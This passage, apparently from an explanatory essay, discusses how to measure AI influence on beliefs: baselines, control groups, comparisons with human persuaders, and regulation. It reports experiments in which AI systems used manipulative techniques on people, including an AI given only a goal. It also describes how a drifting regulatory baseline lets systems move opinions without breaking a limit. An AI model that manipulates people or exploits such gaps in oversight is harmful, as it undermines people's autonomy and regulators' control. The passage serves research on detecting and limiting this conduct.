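The AI told to manipulate strengthened views most often in health and least often in finance. The order is reversed in the odds ratios, because the cards worked so well in health and so poorly in finance. Akbulut and colleagues recognise the stronger health baseline could explain part of the difference. They suggest people may have found the health cards, which posed as reviews from a focus group, more appealing than the views of financial analysts. The raw percentages aren't necessarily a better guide, because people may change their answers more readily on some subjects than others. An odds ratio near 1 in health means the AI did about as well as the cards, not that it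 had no influence.

The comparison with cards also can't show what manipulation contributes, because ordinary persuasion changes minds too. An AI that argues honestly for the same side would be a better baseline for that question. The AI with only a goal comes closest, though 8.8% of its messages about public policy contained a manipulative technique, compared with 30.3% for the AI told to manipulate. The results for the two AIs differ by only 1 point in the public policy row. The instruction to manipulate added 7 points in finance and 9 in health, and both differences were statistically significant.

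Comparisons between countries also need a baseline. Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between India and the other two countries, but their tests combined the experimental conditions. People in one country may be more willing to sign petitions or spend a bonus, whatever they have read. Showing that the AI's influence differs between countries would require comparing how much more it influenced people than the cards did in each country.

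In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues instead compare AI with skilled human persuaders. This comparison suits a campaign deciding whether to replace its canvassers, or a regulator asking whether AI exceeds a kind of influence that society already accepts. Suppose a canvasser in the invented experiment would have raised support to 58%. The AI's lead is then 2 points per conversation, but the AI can hold far more conversations. Compared with no contact, a canvasser who talks to 1,000 people gains 50 supporters, and an AI that talks to a million gains 70,000. Measuring total influence therefore still requires the comparison with no contact, since the comparison with a human only shows who is more persuasive per conversation.

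### When hardly anyone is uninfluenced

Each of these baselines becomes harder to use once most people talk to AI systems. An opinion recorded before an experiment may already reflect earlier conversations, so researchers who use it as the baseline measure only what the next conversation adds.

A control group with no AI contact is even harder to find. Suppose a share $c$ of the control group talks to a similar AI at home, and those conversations have the same effect. Support in the control group is then $53+7c$, and the measured influence is $7(1-c)$ points. If 80% of the group talks to an AI at home, the measured influence falls from 7 points to 1.4, even though AI now influences more people. Recruiting only people who never use AI would avoid this problem, but they may differ from everyone else in ways that affect how they respond.

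Researchers could instead ask some users to stop using the platform. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This measures the effect of stopping now, after the platform has already helped shape users' tastes and friendships. In the terms used for impact penalties, stopping now is closer to stepwise inaction than to a world in which the platform never existed.

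A baseline that removes one system also differs from a baseline that removes them all. Suppose five similar chatbots each raise support to 60%, and anyone who loses access to one switches to another. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has no influence by the first baseline. Removing all five would lower support by 7 points. A company can test the effect of removing its own chatbot, but only regulators or companies acting together could test the effect of removing all five.

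Neutral texts and random feeds are easier to preserve as baselines, because researchers can still write neutral texts and platforms can still randomise feeds. Researchers could use either to measure a system's added effect on people as they are now, but not to learn what those people would have been like without years of AI. Human persuaders can also still serve as a baseline, but if they prepare their arguments with AI, the experiment no longer compares AI with unaided people.

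If a regulator limits systems to moving people 1 point from a baseline each year, but updates the baseline annually to match current practice, systems can move people 10 points in ten years without ever breaking the limit. A fixed historical baseline prevents this, but the regulator then has to estimate how people would have changed since that date without the systems' influence. Platforms could make this easier by introducing new features to randomly chosen groups at different times and keeping the records, though the last group stops being a useful control once it gets access.

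Some measures don't require a comparison with uninfluenced people. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. Investigators can check those beliefs against evidence. Researchers can also count manipulative techniques in transcripts, and Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to do this. The model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of a harder set. Even a perfect count wouldn't measure how often an AI's attempts to manipulate people succeeded.
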